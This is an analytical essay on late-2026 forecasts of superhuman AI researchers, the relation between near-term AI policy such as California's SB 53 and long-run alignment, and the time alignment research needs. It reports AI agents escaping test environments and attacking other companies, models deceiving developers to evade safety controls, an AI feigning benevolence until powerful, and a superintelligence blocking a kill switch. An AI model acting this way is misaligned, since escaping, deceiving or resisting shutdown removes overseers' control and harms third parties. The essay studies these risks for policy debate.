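The index-point method gives December if staff's reports are accurate, or July if AI was no real help a year earlier, because the whole speed-up must then have happened within 12 months. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year, but only if better software can sustain an intelligence explosion without more hardware.

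Several of these methods could give dates that are too late because they leave out the speedup from further automation. The one based on productivity could also give a date that is too early, because staff may overestimate how much AI helps them. Five of the six dates fall in 2027, but they are not independent evidence, because they rely heavily on Anthropic's data and an error in METR's estimate would affect more than one of them.

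The group arrived at the February 2027 date by discarding every simulation that did not show AI speeding up progress by about 1.7x in November 2026. In the typical remaining simulation, AI's research taste already matched a median researcher's by September, so little was left to automate. When the group also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May, the date moved later, because a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months is slower than the rise in most of those simulations.

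Hardly any simulations pass this filter. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November. Filtering finds the settings under which the model could have been right, but it does not help if the model's structure is wrong. The group looked for the cause of its error but reached no firm conclusion.

A result this unexpected is also a reason to check the measurement. Say a forecaster gave a 4% chance to a speed-up of at least 1.7x before METR's report, and METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time if it existed. If METR would also report one 10% of the time when it didn't exist, the forecaster should now put the chance at 25%. If that false alarm rate is only 2%, the chance is about 63%. The size of the update depends on how reliable METR's method is, which is hard to judge because of the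 redactions. The forecasters also had other evidence, though they named the METR report as the most important single source.

Their final forecasts combine these calculations with judgement. All of them thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35% to 65% chance that TED-AI, which could automate all white-collar work, would arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of the first milestone before 2029, and Lifland's median had been about 2030. They estimated that the AI-driven speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. The forecasts assume no substantial, deliberate slowdown in development, which the group used them to argue for.

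### What other researchers expect, and of what

Other well-known researchers gave similar warnings about different events. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of AI from human feedback and sits on OpenAI's board, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows development. He has also said there is a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster kills very large numbers of people or someone overthrows the government. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in November 2026. These are three separate forecasts, because a mass-casualty disaster might not require superintelligence and a superintelligence might not take over.

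Cotra said that some of the evidence "naively implies" that AI would reach "extreme superintelligence" within a year. She was describing where a simple extrapolation leads, which is a weaker claim than a forecast that it will happen. She also concluded from METR's report and Anthropic's own safety policy that the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". That could be true even if superintelligence were still many years away. As recently as 2022, her median for transformative AI had been about 2040.

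Mowshowitz thought a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat less likely than not. Unless someone slowed development, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He thought it possible but unlikely that humanity would lose control of its future during 2027. He worried that some people expected full superintelligence in 2027 instead of treating it as one possibility. The METR report changed his mind only slightly, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing a similar pace for months. He thought anyone who changed their mind a lot had ignored what the two companies were saying.

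Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer, said at the Toronto lectures that superintelligence was closer than expected and that people did not know how to keep it under control. The remark shows that he now expects superintelligence sooner than he did before, but it includes no date to compare with the other forecasts.

Vague milestones make some of the warnings hard to interpret. Lifland wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee replied that some people use this kind of phrase to mean extinction and others use it to mean a gradual loss of influence.

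Mother Jones reports that most people who specialise in these dangers still expect the extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months, and do not consider them inevitable. It adds that Cotra and Christiano are married, which is one reason not to treat their warnings as fully independent evidence.

### Other explanations for the acceleration

METR may be right that progress accelerated but wrong about the cause. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist points out that the best scores on Epoch's index had already begun rising about twice as fast in 2024, around the time OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Other companies' models did not start improving faster then. Anthropic's did in late 2025, by a similar factor. On this account, each company sped up once, at different times, rather than the whole industry speeding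 up twice.

On this account, Anthropic benefited late from the same training methods. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's 2024 acceleration, because the agents were not yet good enough. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) also credited reasoning models with an acceleration on three of four measures of AI capability.

METR accepts part of this argument. It thinks causes other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow. But the two explanations imply different trends. A better training method, adopted once, should produce a steeper straight line, whereas the line should keep getting steeper if AI is increasingly speeding up its own development. METR saw evidence that some growth rates had risen again recently, but one year of scores from a single company is not much data for telling a straight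 line from a curve.

Computing power is another possible cause of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models, but Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that researchers also need computing power to test ideas, and that Anthropic would want more of it as AI made its researchers more productive. Under Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and research computing power doubles the rate of software progress, while doubling labour alone multiplies it by only about 1.46. After allowing for this, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who similarly found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

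How much of the acceleration to credit to AI depends partly on definitions. If Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made such power more useful, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration too. Whether the growth can continue matters more for a forecast. A company can run as many copies of a useful AI researcher as its hardware allows, but to run more it has to buy more chips, and suppliers have to make them.

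### OpenAI's smaller speed-up

On 18 November, OpenAI released its own data in *Research acceleration* (2026). Agents completed an estimated 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. The trend could overstate agents' progress if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, or understate it if they trusted better agents with harder tasks.

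Success rates varied widely by type of work. Agents completed 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

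In October, AI agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. The median researcher's use cost $2,400 a day at list prices. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team for three months to keep access to the best agents.

Yet the models themselves improved only slightly faster. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), from a Russian technology site, reports that OpenAI's best models had gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's version of Epoch's index, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. By Naam's rule of thumb, this increase of about 17% would shorten the doubling time of the 80% horizon from about 4.3 months to 3.7. Even this small difference is doubtful, because OpenAI's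 models score higher on the company's version of the index than on the original.

OpenAI's 17% contradicts METR's 1.9x for Anthropic less directly than it seems to, because the two figures use different baselines. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, including the period before its late-2025 acceleration. OpenAI's baseline starts after reasoning models had already steepened the trend. If both companies sped up once, at different times, these baselines would show a large increase at Anthropic and a small one at OpenAI. Still, OpenAI's agents did 11 times as much work in October as in May, and the index shows no comparable jump in progress, so a large increase in agents' work can evidently produce little extra progress, at least at first.

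OpenAI's researchers also credited people with most of the main ideas. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), the pretraining researchers attributed every central idea in GPT-6 Astra, released in September, to humans. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Others complained that agents lacked research taste. These accounts are hard to reconcile with the AI Futures Project's filtered simulations, in which AI had typically matched a median researcher's taste by September. They don't directly contradict the simulations, though, because the central ideas in a leading model probably come from researchers well above the median, and the simulations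 describe Anthropic's pace.

Later in November, OpenAI published figures that fit a faster pace better. They track each model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text it has not seen, after initial training but before any further training. thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* describes little improvement between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and a large improvement between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. The measure leaves out all progress from later training, which accounts for most of what OpenAI achieved between 2023 and late 2025. OpenAI also admitted that it had tested the models on only a small amount of text, and Ord suspected that the shape of the graph might be an artefact of the measurement.

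### Benchmarks and real work

Naam's objection applies to almost every forecast that relies on benchmarks. Using internal company data, he estimated that AI's 80% time horizon on real research tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Index scores implied time horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also calculated that the original *AI 2027* scenario had overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

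Naam had already raised OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear or impossible assignments and for faulty tools. These problems matter a great deal at an 80% threshold, because if 15% of assignments were impossible as written, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest to reach it. He concluded that the uncertainty in this correction did not change his argument.

Some of the gap is unsurprising, because benchmark tasks come with clear instructions and automatic grading, while real work often has neither. METR also times skilled programmers who are new to the particular problem, and an expert in that area might be up to ten times faster. Even if this difference in speed explained a full factor of ten, the real results would still be three or four times worse than the benchmarks imply.

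A constant 33-fold gap would delay the forecasts but not overturn them. It amounts to about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. Naam makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, citing OpenAI's 80% horizon, which grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend predicted. That comparison covers only four months at one company.

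The trend also looks different at lower success rates. In March, OpenAI's agents completed 23% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, and in October they completed 35% of tasks twice as long. The length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. Agents may be learning to attempt longer tasks sooner than they learn to do short ones reliably. Reliability probably matters more to a company deciding whether it still needs human researchers.

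AI abilities are advancing fastest on tasks where people can check the answer. Mother Jones reported that in November one of Anthropic's mathematicians announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with Claude. Armstrong and Sotala had used that problem as their example of progress that needs insight. The same month, OpenAI reported that its agents failed three-quarters of assignments to write model-serving code. The index METR used favours tasks with checkable answers, so it could show a real doubling in the rate of progress on them while progress on messier work was slower.

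Naam's figures measure what agents finish alone, so they are weaker evidence against the speed-up METR reported. METR attributed most of AI's effect to assistance, and an agent that fails half its assignments can still save a researcher hours if the failures are easy to spot. A Superhuman AI Researcher, however, would have no human to spot its failures. If agents can be trusted with only about 15 minutes of real research work, they would have to improve extremely quickly to reach that milestone in 2027.

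## Whether near-term policy and long-run alignment are separate jobs

If AI can replace the best human researchers as early as 2027, most of the law that applies to it will be law that legislators have already passed or are debating now, much of it written for present-day systems. Whether such law matters for Friendly AI depends on whether the traditional view's second premise is true, that policy for existing AI and the design of a friendly superintelligence are separate jobs.

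### The argument for separation

The argument runs as follows.

1. The problems differ. Present-day policy deals with biased decisions, criminal misuse and lost jobs, while Friendly AI research deals with the goals of a superintelligence.
2. The tools differ. Policy works through laws, fines and company rules, and alignment works through technical design.
3. The deadlines differ. Present harms need a response now, and superintelligence is decades away.
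4. So progress on one job does little for the other.

These three premises do not show that policy and alignment are separate in the sense that matters, because that also requires that neither depends on the other. A chemist who designs a drug and a regulator who licenses it solve different problems with different tools, yet patients need both. The early literature on Friendly AI supports each premise, but much of it counts against the conclusion.

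In the policy chapter of *Creating Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky compared regulation, "relinquishment" (an agreement not to develop AI at all) and selective support for projects that take Friendliness seriously. He favoured only selective support. His main objection to regulation was that he did not believe anyone could write a law that was verifiable in court and also guaranteed a Friendly AI. An inspector can find out whether a self-replicating nanomachine encrypts its blueprint, but not whether programmers fooled themselves while explaining their values to an AI. He compared a law requiring Friendliness to one requiring modular code (code built from self-contained parts). Programmers who understood the idea would try to write it anyway, and the rest would write code that only looked modular.

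He also expected lawmakers to choose the wrong rules. Every proposal he had heard for a compulsory feature involved something "unbreakable" or "nontamperable", like Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Such rules are reassuring and fairly easy to enforce, but he thought that once an AI stops wanting to be Friendly, its designers have already lost. He thought an expert review board would help only if at least one leading project was less competent than the board, and that it might disrupt all the others. He preferred to rely on the most advanced projects having the brightest researchers.

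Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, had called for relinquishment in 2000. Yudkowsky replied that humanity lacked the unity to do it. Even if most countries banned AI, cheaper computing power would bring it within reach of states that ignored the ban, then small groups, and eventually a lone hacker. He suggested that believers in worldwide relinquishment try it first on nuclear weapons, which have few civilian uses. He also saw no benefit in delay, because more computing power makes AI easier to build without making Friendliness any easier. Selective support was more practical because each new supporter helps a little, whereas a ban achieves nothing until its backers have enough power to impose it.

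Most of this is an argument that policy would do harm, not that it would make no difference. Yudkowsky predicted that outlawing AI research would give the lead to groups that cared less about Friendliness. He also considered a future in which computing power was so plentiful that Friendliness became a serious burden on a project. He thought humanity might survive ten leading projects in that situation, but not a hundred. If, for example, each project independently has a 99% chance of taking proper care, the chance that all of them do is 90% with ten projects and 37% with a hundred. A policy that changed the number of projects, or who ran them, would therefore change the chance of a good outcome, even though no law could write the AI's goals.

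The institute's 2010 paper has the same tension. Yudkowsky and colleagues replied to Joy that well-designed AI could help eradicate diseases and reduce nuclear risks, and that these benefits would make a restrictive treaty hard to enforce, so they concentrated on Friendly AI. Yet they also wanted to encourage research on methods of international cooperation and ways to avoid an arms race, which the competitor most willing to give up safety for speed might win.

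### Technical work over strategy in 2013

MIRI came closest to treating the two jobs as separate in 2013, when it cut its public outreach and turned to the mathematics of Friendly AI. It still thought that good "strategic research", on how technologies will develop and which interventions would help, was highly valuable (MIRI, 2013). But few people could do it well, and MIRI believed it had an advantage in technical work. Mathematicians would also engage with a clearly stated problem whether or not they worried about AI. The Fields medallist Timothy Gowers had commented on one draft result within hours after it appeared on MIRI's blog.

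A year later MIRI confirmed that it was leaving most outreach and strategy to other groups, including institutes at Oxford and Cambridge. Dividing the labour this way makes sense when several jobs need doing, but it doesn't imply that success at one is independent of success at the others.

In October 2013, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser had discussed the choice with Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and two machine learning researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, Yudkowsky says that civilisation was not handling the problem and that he didn't expect this to change, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it". He had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" with results that would make its system safe. He thought the developers would have to care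 about safety from the start, and far more than AI projects did in 2013.

Steinhardt thought that the more technical work researchers do in advance, the later a developer can add safety to a system. If safety has to be there from the start, less technical work is needed but much more outreach. On this view the two kinds of work partly substitute for each other, so deciding how much of one to do requires estimating how much of the other will get done. On Yudkowsky's stricter view, safety can't be added late, so developers' attitudes matter even more. Safety then depends on what developers choose to do years earlier, and policy is one of the few ways to influence that choice.

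Muehlhauser gave a reason to think that alignment work can also inform policy. He expected some strategic insights to come only from trying to design a Friendly AI, such as how much extra work it would take to turn a general AI into a safe one. A government would want to know this when deciding how strictly to regulate AI companies.

### Do present and future problems share causes?

A few years later, researchers who study AI's effects on society also began to question this separation. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019) called the perceived gap a mistake. They argued that policies, research directions and collaborations developed for present problems could significantly affect long-term outcomes. They also thought that researchers working on present problems could use the forecasts and contingency plans of long-term researchers.

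Some present and future failures have the same causes. Nobody can fully read what a neural network has learned. A court that uses one to advise on parole may be unable to tell whether the network relies on a stand-in for race, and the developer of a superintelligence may be unable to tell what its goals are. Commercial pressure can also lead a company to release a system without enough testing, whether the danger is unfair loan decisions or loss of control.

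Problems with the same cause may still need different remedies. An auditor can compare how often the parole system recommends release for people of different races without understanding how it works. The same approach could fail badly with a superintelligence because, as Yudkowsky and colleagues warned, an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful enough to stop pretending. Job losses support the argument for separation even more strongly. An AI that perfectly follows its owner's instructions could put as many people out of work as a misaligned one, and probably more, since employers would trust it.

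Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, attributed much of the confusion to the labels. They found that researchers used "near-term" and "long-term" to mean at least four different things, each a matter of degree.

| Dimension | "Near-term" | "Long-term" |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Current AI systems | Much more advanced systems |
| Impacts | Immediate effects on society | Effects far in the future |
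| Certainty | Fairly well-understood issues | Speculative issues |
| Extremity | Harm on any scale | Very large-scale harm |

A problem can be near-term in the AI capabilities it involves and long-term in its effects. Prunkl and Whittlestone gave the example of current algorithms that entrench inequality or change what people expect of privacy, with effects that could last for generations. They thought researchers had neglected such questions because the questions fit neither label. A superintelligence that arrived in 2028 and caused a disaster the same year would combine very advanced capabilities with an immediate effect.

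The labels also made it harder to see what people disagreed about. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that superintelligence was no threat, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom, whom Etzioni was criticising, had never assumed it was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two sides really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the problem now. The AI researcher Andrew Ng expressed doubt about feasibility when he compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars before anyone had set foot there.

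### Tools and deadlines

A law can determine who may build an AI, how fast, and what they must demonstrate first, though it cannot design the AI itself. Yudkowsky's objection about verification is strongest against laws that dictate a design. It is much weaker against a limit on computing power or a requirement to test a system before release, because inspectors can count chips and read test results.

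His other objection, that some people would evade a ban, relied on AI becoming cheap enough for a lone hacker to build. So far the most capable models have come from a few companies that have billions of dollars in revenue and are easy for governments to find. This could change as the cost of reproducing older capabilities falls, so the objection applies more to a permanent ban than to rules for the next few years.

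MIRI's history is the best evidence of how much the separation depended on having time. In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. The research push it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and it doubted that technical work would succeed unless policy gave researchers more time. In a poll of most of its researchers in autumn 2023, the median expected wait for AGI was nine years and the mean was 14.6. MIRI now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, although its founder had dismissed relinquishment in 2001.

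Another reason, besides shorter timelines, was that the public and policymakers took the risk of extinction more seriously in 2023 than MIRI had expected. A staff member named Lisa dissented in a footnote, arguing that research was still MIRI's main strength and that regulation depended on technical work, because officials needed help to write safety standards and measure compliance.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, proposed no longer calling superintelligence "long-term", because many leading experts thought it might arrive within the decade. The forecasts of late 2026 strengthen his case. They don't make near-term policy and long-run alignment the same job, since unrelated tasks can have the same deadline, but they rule out dealing with today's AI first and superintelligence afterwards.

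### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) is a useful test of all three premises. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out its main duties. The law covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, every three months, send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. All covered developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law also protects whistleblowers.

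California's SB 53 treats present misuse and future loss of control together. According to La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes expert-level help with biological weapons, serious cyberattacks that AI carries out autonomously, and AI that escapes the control of its developers or users. Companies must also report a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls, a central worry of alignment research. But SB 53 does not deal with bias or job losses. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* notes that the state has other laws on deepfakes and automated decisions. Legislators evidently thought that only some present problems belong with the risks of superintelligence.

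SB 53 requires disclosure but prescribes no technical design. Its sponsor adopted the phrase "trust, but verify" for this approach in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted in 2001. A court can establish whether a company published a framework and whether it lied about following it, but a company could obey every clause and still build a misaligned superintelligence. The penalties are also small, with a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue at the rate it reached in September 2026.

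The law can still affect alignment indirectly. A report of a model deceiving its developers could alert officials, and possibly other companies, to a failure that might otherwise stay secret. The quarterly summaries cover models before release, which matters because a company would probably use an automated researcher internally before releasing it.

Senator Scott Wiener introduced a stricter bill before SB 53, in February 2024, and Newsom vetoed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reports that the earlier bill required third-party audits, which SB 53 left out. SB 53 took effect about 23 months after the first bill was introduced. At that pace, a bill introduced in December 2026 would take effect in November 2028, after the date by which the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect a Superhuman AI Researcher. Even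 if AGI doesn't arrive until 2033, the summit attendees' median forecast, there is time for only about three such attempts. A law written for current models may therefore still be in force when much more capable systems arrive.

In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other companies' systems. California's SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, so its reporting rules did not cover these incidents. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September the governor asked officials to recommend, by 16 November, how to extend reporting to such incidents, require outside evaluators and make companies install a "kill switch".

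The kill switch is the kind of rule Yudkowsky expected politicians to prefer. It is easy to understand and inspect, but a superintelligence might well prevent anyone from using it. It could still be useful for the agents that escaped in 2026, which were far from superintelligent. A rule can therefore be right for present systems and give false confidence about later ones, so the people who write it have good reason to talk to alignment researchers.

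State AI laws may not last long enough to matter. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 to discourage states from regulating AI, and he has called demands for a slowdown a "conspiracy".

### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

The two jobs could help each other technically and still compete for money and attention. Complaints about this competition are at least ten years old. Baum (2016) quoted the Microsoft researcher Kate Crawford, who called the focus on superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made the same complaint, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes it. Häggström, whose own work is mostly on AI safety, had expected to find the safety and ethics camps telling each other to be quiet, but he found that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics side.

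Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) made a careful version of the complaint in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, written for AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated systems. They accepted that work on present accountability and on long-term safety could in theory inform each other, but thought this stopped working when people multiplied a small chance of extinction by an almost unlimited number of future lives, because no present harm could outweigh the result. They added that the probabilities were personal judgements that looked like data, and that violations of basic rights should never be subject to such trade-offs. They also suspected that AI companies liked the focus on extinction because it did not threaten their current business.

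The point about future generations is somewhat weaker now that timelines have shortened. Someone who expects superintelligence within ten years can leave unborn people out of the calculation, because a 1% chance of killing the roughly eight billion people alive today is already 80 million expected deaths. The objection that the 1% is a guess still stands, as does the objection about rights.

Loi and colleagues also cited $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research. This shows that the field has money, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to work on bias or surveillance. A funder motivated by extinction risk might have spent it on preventing pandemics instead. Loi and colleagues further suggested that human rights violations could weaken democracy, making it harder for societies to cooperate and leaving them unable to deal with an existential threat.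 If so, protecting people from present abuses is partly a way to prepare for superintelligence.

Whether attention to one risk reduces attention to another is an empirical question. Häggström described two possibilities. If the total amount of concern about AI is fixed, any concern AI safety gains is taken from AI ethics. But warnings about extinction could also make people take AI more seriously in general, and some of the extra concern could go to present harms.

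Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 from the United States and 1,500 from Britain, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, with opening text, about AI as an existential threat. Other groups read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

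Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms. Hoes and Gilardi worried that this question mixed up how likely a harm was with how bad it would be, so they asked about each separately in the second study. The table shows how much reading about existential risk changed the average ratings. A dash means they reported no estimate.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
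| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm within ten years (1 to 10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm if it occurs (1 to 10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with so many tests some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, only three of the effects in the table remained significant: both increases for existential harm, and the first study's increase for immediate harm. The one sign of distraction was the fall of 0.42 points in the second study, which narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (corrected p = 0.051). The third study repeated the question and found a small, statistically insignificant rise. Every group in that study considered immediate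 harms more likely than existential ones.

These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation. We can learn less from them about the critics' actual complaint, because participants could rate both kinds of risk highly, while legislatures have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. The experiments also measured reactions to a single set of headlines, not the effect of months of news coverage. Hoes's summary in a University of Zurich press release was that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

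Häggström cites two earlier studies that support the same conclusion. Grunewald found that several measures of attention and funding for AI ethics rose substantially over the rest of 2023, after the open letters about extinction that spring. The release of GPT-4 that spring may have caused some of the rise. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who first read about AI safety concerns showed more support for tackling AI ethics problems.

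For campaigners, the more pressing problem may be that warnings of extinction don't hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argued that this is partly because people avoid thinking about death and underestimate exponential growth. Concern rose more when messages were about jobs, relationships and mental health. However, Jefferson Public Radio describes a panic in September 2026 after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone. AI agents had also just attacked real companies, so the warning coincided with a harm that people could see.

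Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommended keeping the assessment of a risk apart from the politics around it. A company may find it convenient to talk about extinction, but that has no bearing on how likely extinction is. Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the gap*, looked for policies that the short-term and long-term camps could both support without agreeing on the reasons. Independent audits are a plausible example. CBS News reports that California passed two laws in 2026 to set standards for AI auditors and register them. Someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about deceptive superintelligence could both have supported these laws, but they would disagree again over which tests auditors should spend their time on.

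### What remains separate

Law and technical design still do different things. A law can prevent or delay a dangerous system, but it cannot determine what goals a system will have. Even a perfectly enforced worldwide ban on superintelligence would not bring anyone closer to building a Friendly one. Governments would also need to decide when to lift the ban, and MIRI conceded in 2024 that regulators might find it hard to tell when it was safe to proceed. They would need a reliable test of whether an AI's goals are good, which only technical research can provide.

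A technical solution has the opposite limitation, because publishing it doesn't make anyone use it. A company in a close race might skip a method that delayed its next model by six months. A company might also use the method correctly, but for someone with terrible aims. Even if alignment is completely solved, deciding who may operate an aligned system, and for what purposes, is a job for law and politics.

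The more an alignment solution burdens developers, the more it would need legal backing. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected Friendliness to take at most a tenth as much programming effort as the rest of the AI, which would give developers little reason to leave it out. If he was right, persuasion and professional pride might be enough. If alignment instead makes a company fall behind its competitors, companies are much less likely to adopt it voluntarily, and the outcome will depend on whether governments require it of all of them.

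## How much time alignment research needs

Governments can require companies to use an alignment method only after researchers have found one. To find it in time, researchers must start at least as many years before superintelligence arrives as the research takes, so they may need to start now even if superintelligence is decades away. In the early 2010s, Yudkowsky expected an intelligence explosion by 2060. If it came that year and Friendliness needed 40 years of research, the work had to begin by 2020.

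### Work that more people cannot speed up

Extra researchers speed up some kinds of work, such as testing AI models for deceptive behaviour, because a large team can test many models at the same time. Other work has to happen in sequence because each step depends on the one before.

One alignment researcher used invented numbers to illustrate the difference between work that can be done in parallel and work that can't. Suppose that aligning an AGI takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 divide into separate five-year projects, which 180 people could finish in five years. The other 100 form four projects that take 25 years each, however many people join, so the whole programme takes at least 25 years. If AGI is 26 years away, anything that brings it forward by two years is fatal because it leaves only 24 years for the 25-year projects, even if it also completes all 900 person-years of parallel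 work.

The researcher thought that observing present-day systems was mostly work that many people could do at the same time, while developing a theory of how minds pursue goals was mostly work in which each step depended on the last. In mathematics and physics, a generation has often had to learn a subject through flawed concepts before someone younger, with a fresh view of it, found better ones. If alignment needs three such rounds, even 25 years is an optimistic estimate of the time required.

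That figure is an assumption, and other comparisons suggest much shorter times. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord noted that examples from the business literature involved a couple of years at most, though he was less certain about this factor than any other he considered. Business projects seldom require a new science, so these examples probably understate the time alignment needs, but nobody knows by how much.

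### Early work and late work

Ord's main argument for waiting was that people see problems less clearly the further off they are. Someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer might learn that the main danger lay elsewhere, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Someone who starts later knows more about the problem and has better tools.

Other kinds of work are more valuable when done early. A field heading in the wrong direction wastes less effort if it changes course soon. Early training is useful for more years, and an hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of work later. Ord guessed that specific research in 2014 might have less than a tenth of its later value, while work on growth or direction might have ten times its later value. He recommended doing more of this general work over the following decade and leaving more of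 the research on particular risks until afterwards. He made an exception for early research that would show whether a risk was real or attract academics to the field.

This advice assumed a long wait because polls at the time put human-level AI 25 to 35 years away. That decade is now over, and the median attendee at the February 2026 summit expected AGI in 2033. By Ord's reasoning, much more of the effort should now go into direct research.

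Dario Amodei makes a similar case for late work in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Studying their alignment, he says, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal about what goes wrong.

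How much researchers can learn from weaker systems depends on whether the lessons carry over to superintelligence. In a 2013 conversation about MIRI's strategy, whose transcript is on Open Philanthropy's website, Yudkowsky warned that a system could pass 10,000 simulated trials and still fail in the real world, because the real world differs from the simulations. He expected the move to superintelligence to change many conditions that nobody could vary beforehand. If he is right, researchers won't be able to observe part of the problem until it is too late to study it. They can prepare for that part only with theory, which is the more sequential kind of work.

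### The chance of finishing in time

Each of the 59 summit attendees gave a date by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving. If AGI is equally likely to arrive on each of those dates, it has a 22% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, about a 50% chance by the end of 2033, and about a 75% chance by the end of 2036. If alignment needs four years of sequential research and the work starts in January 2027, it would finish at the end of 2030, with a 78% chance of being in time.

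| Research needed | Start in January 2027 | Start in January 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 78% (finishes end of 2030) | about 50% (end of 2033) |
| 7 years | about 50% (end of 2033) | about 25% (end of 2036) |

Waiting lowers the chance of success by the probability that AGI arrives between the two finishing dates. A three-year wait lowers it by 25 to 28 percentage points in both rows, but this is about a third of the four-year programme's chance of success and half of the seven-year programme's. If *N* is 20, the research finishes after the latest date any attendee gave, so it fails whether it starts now or in 2030.

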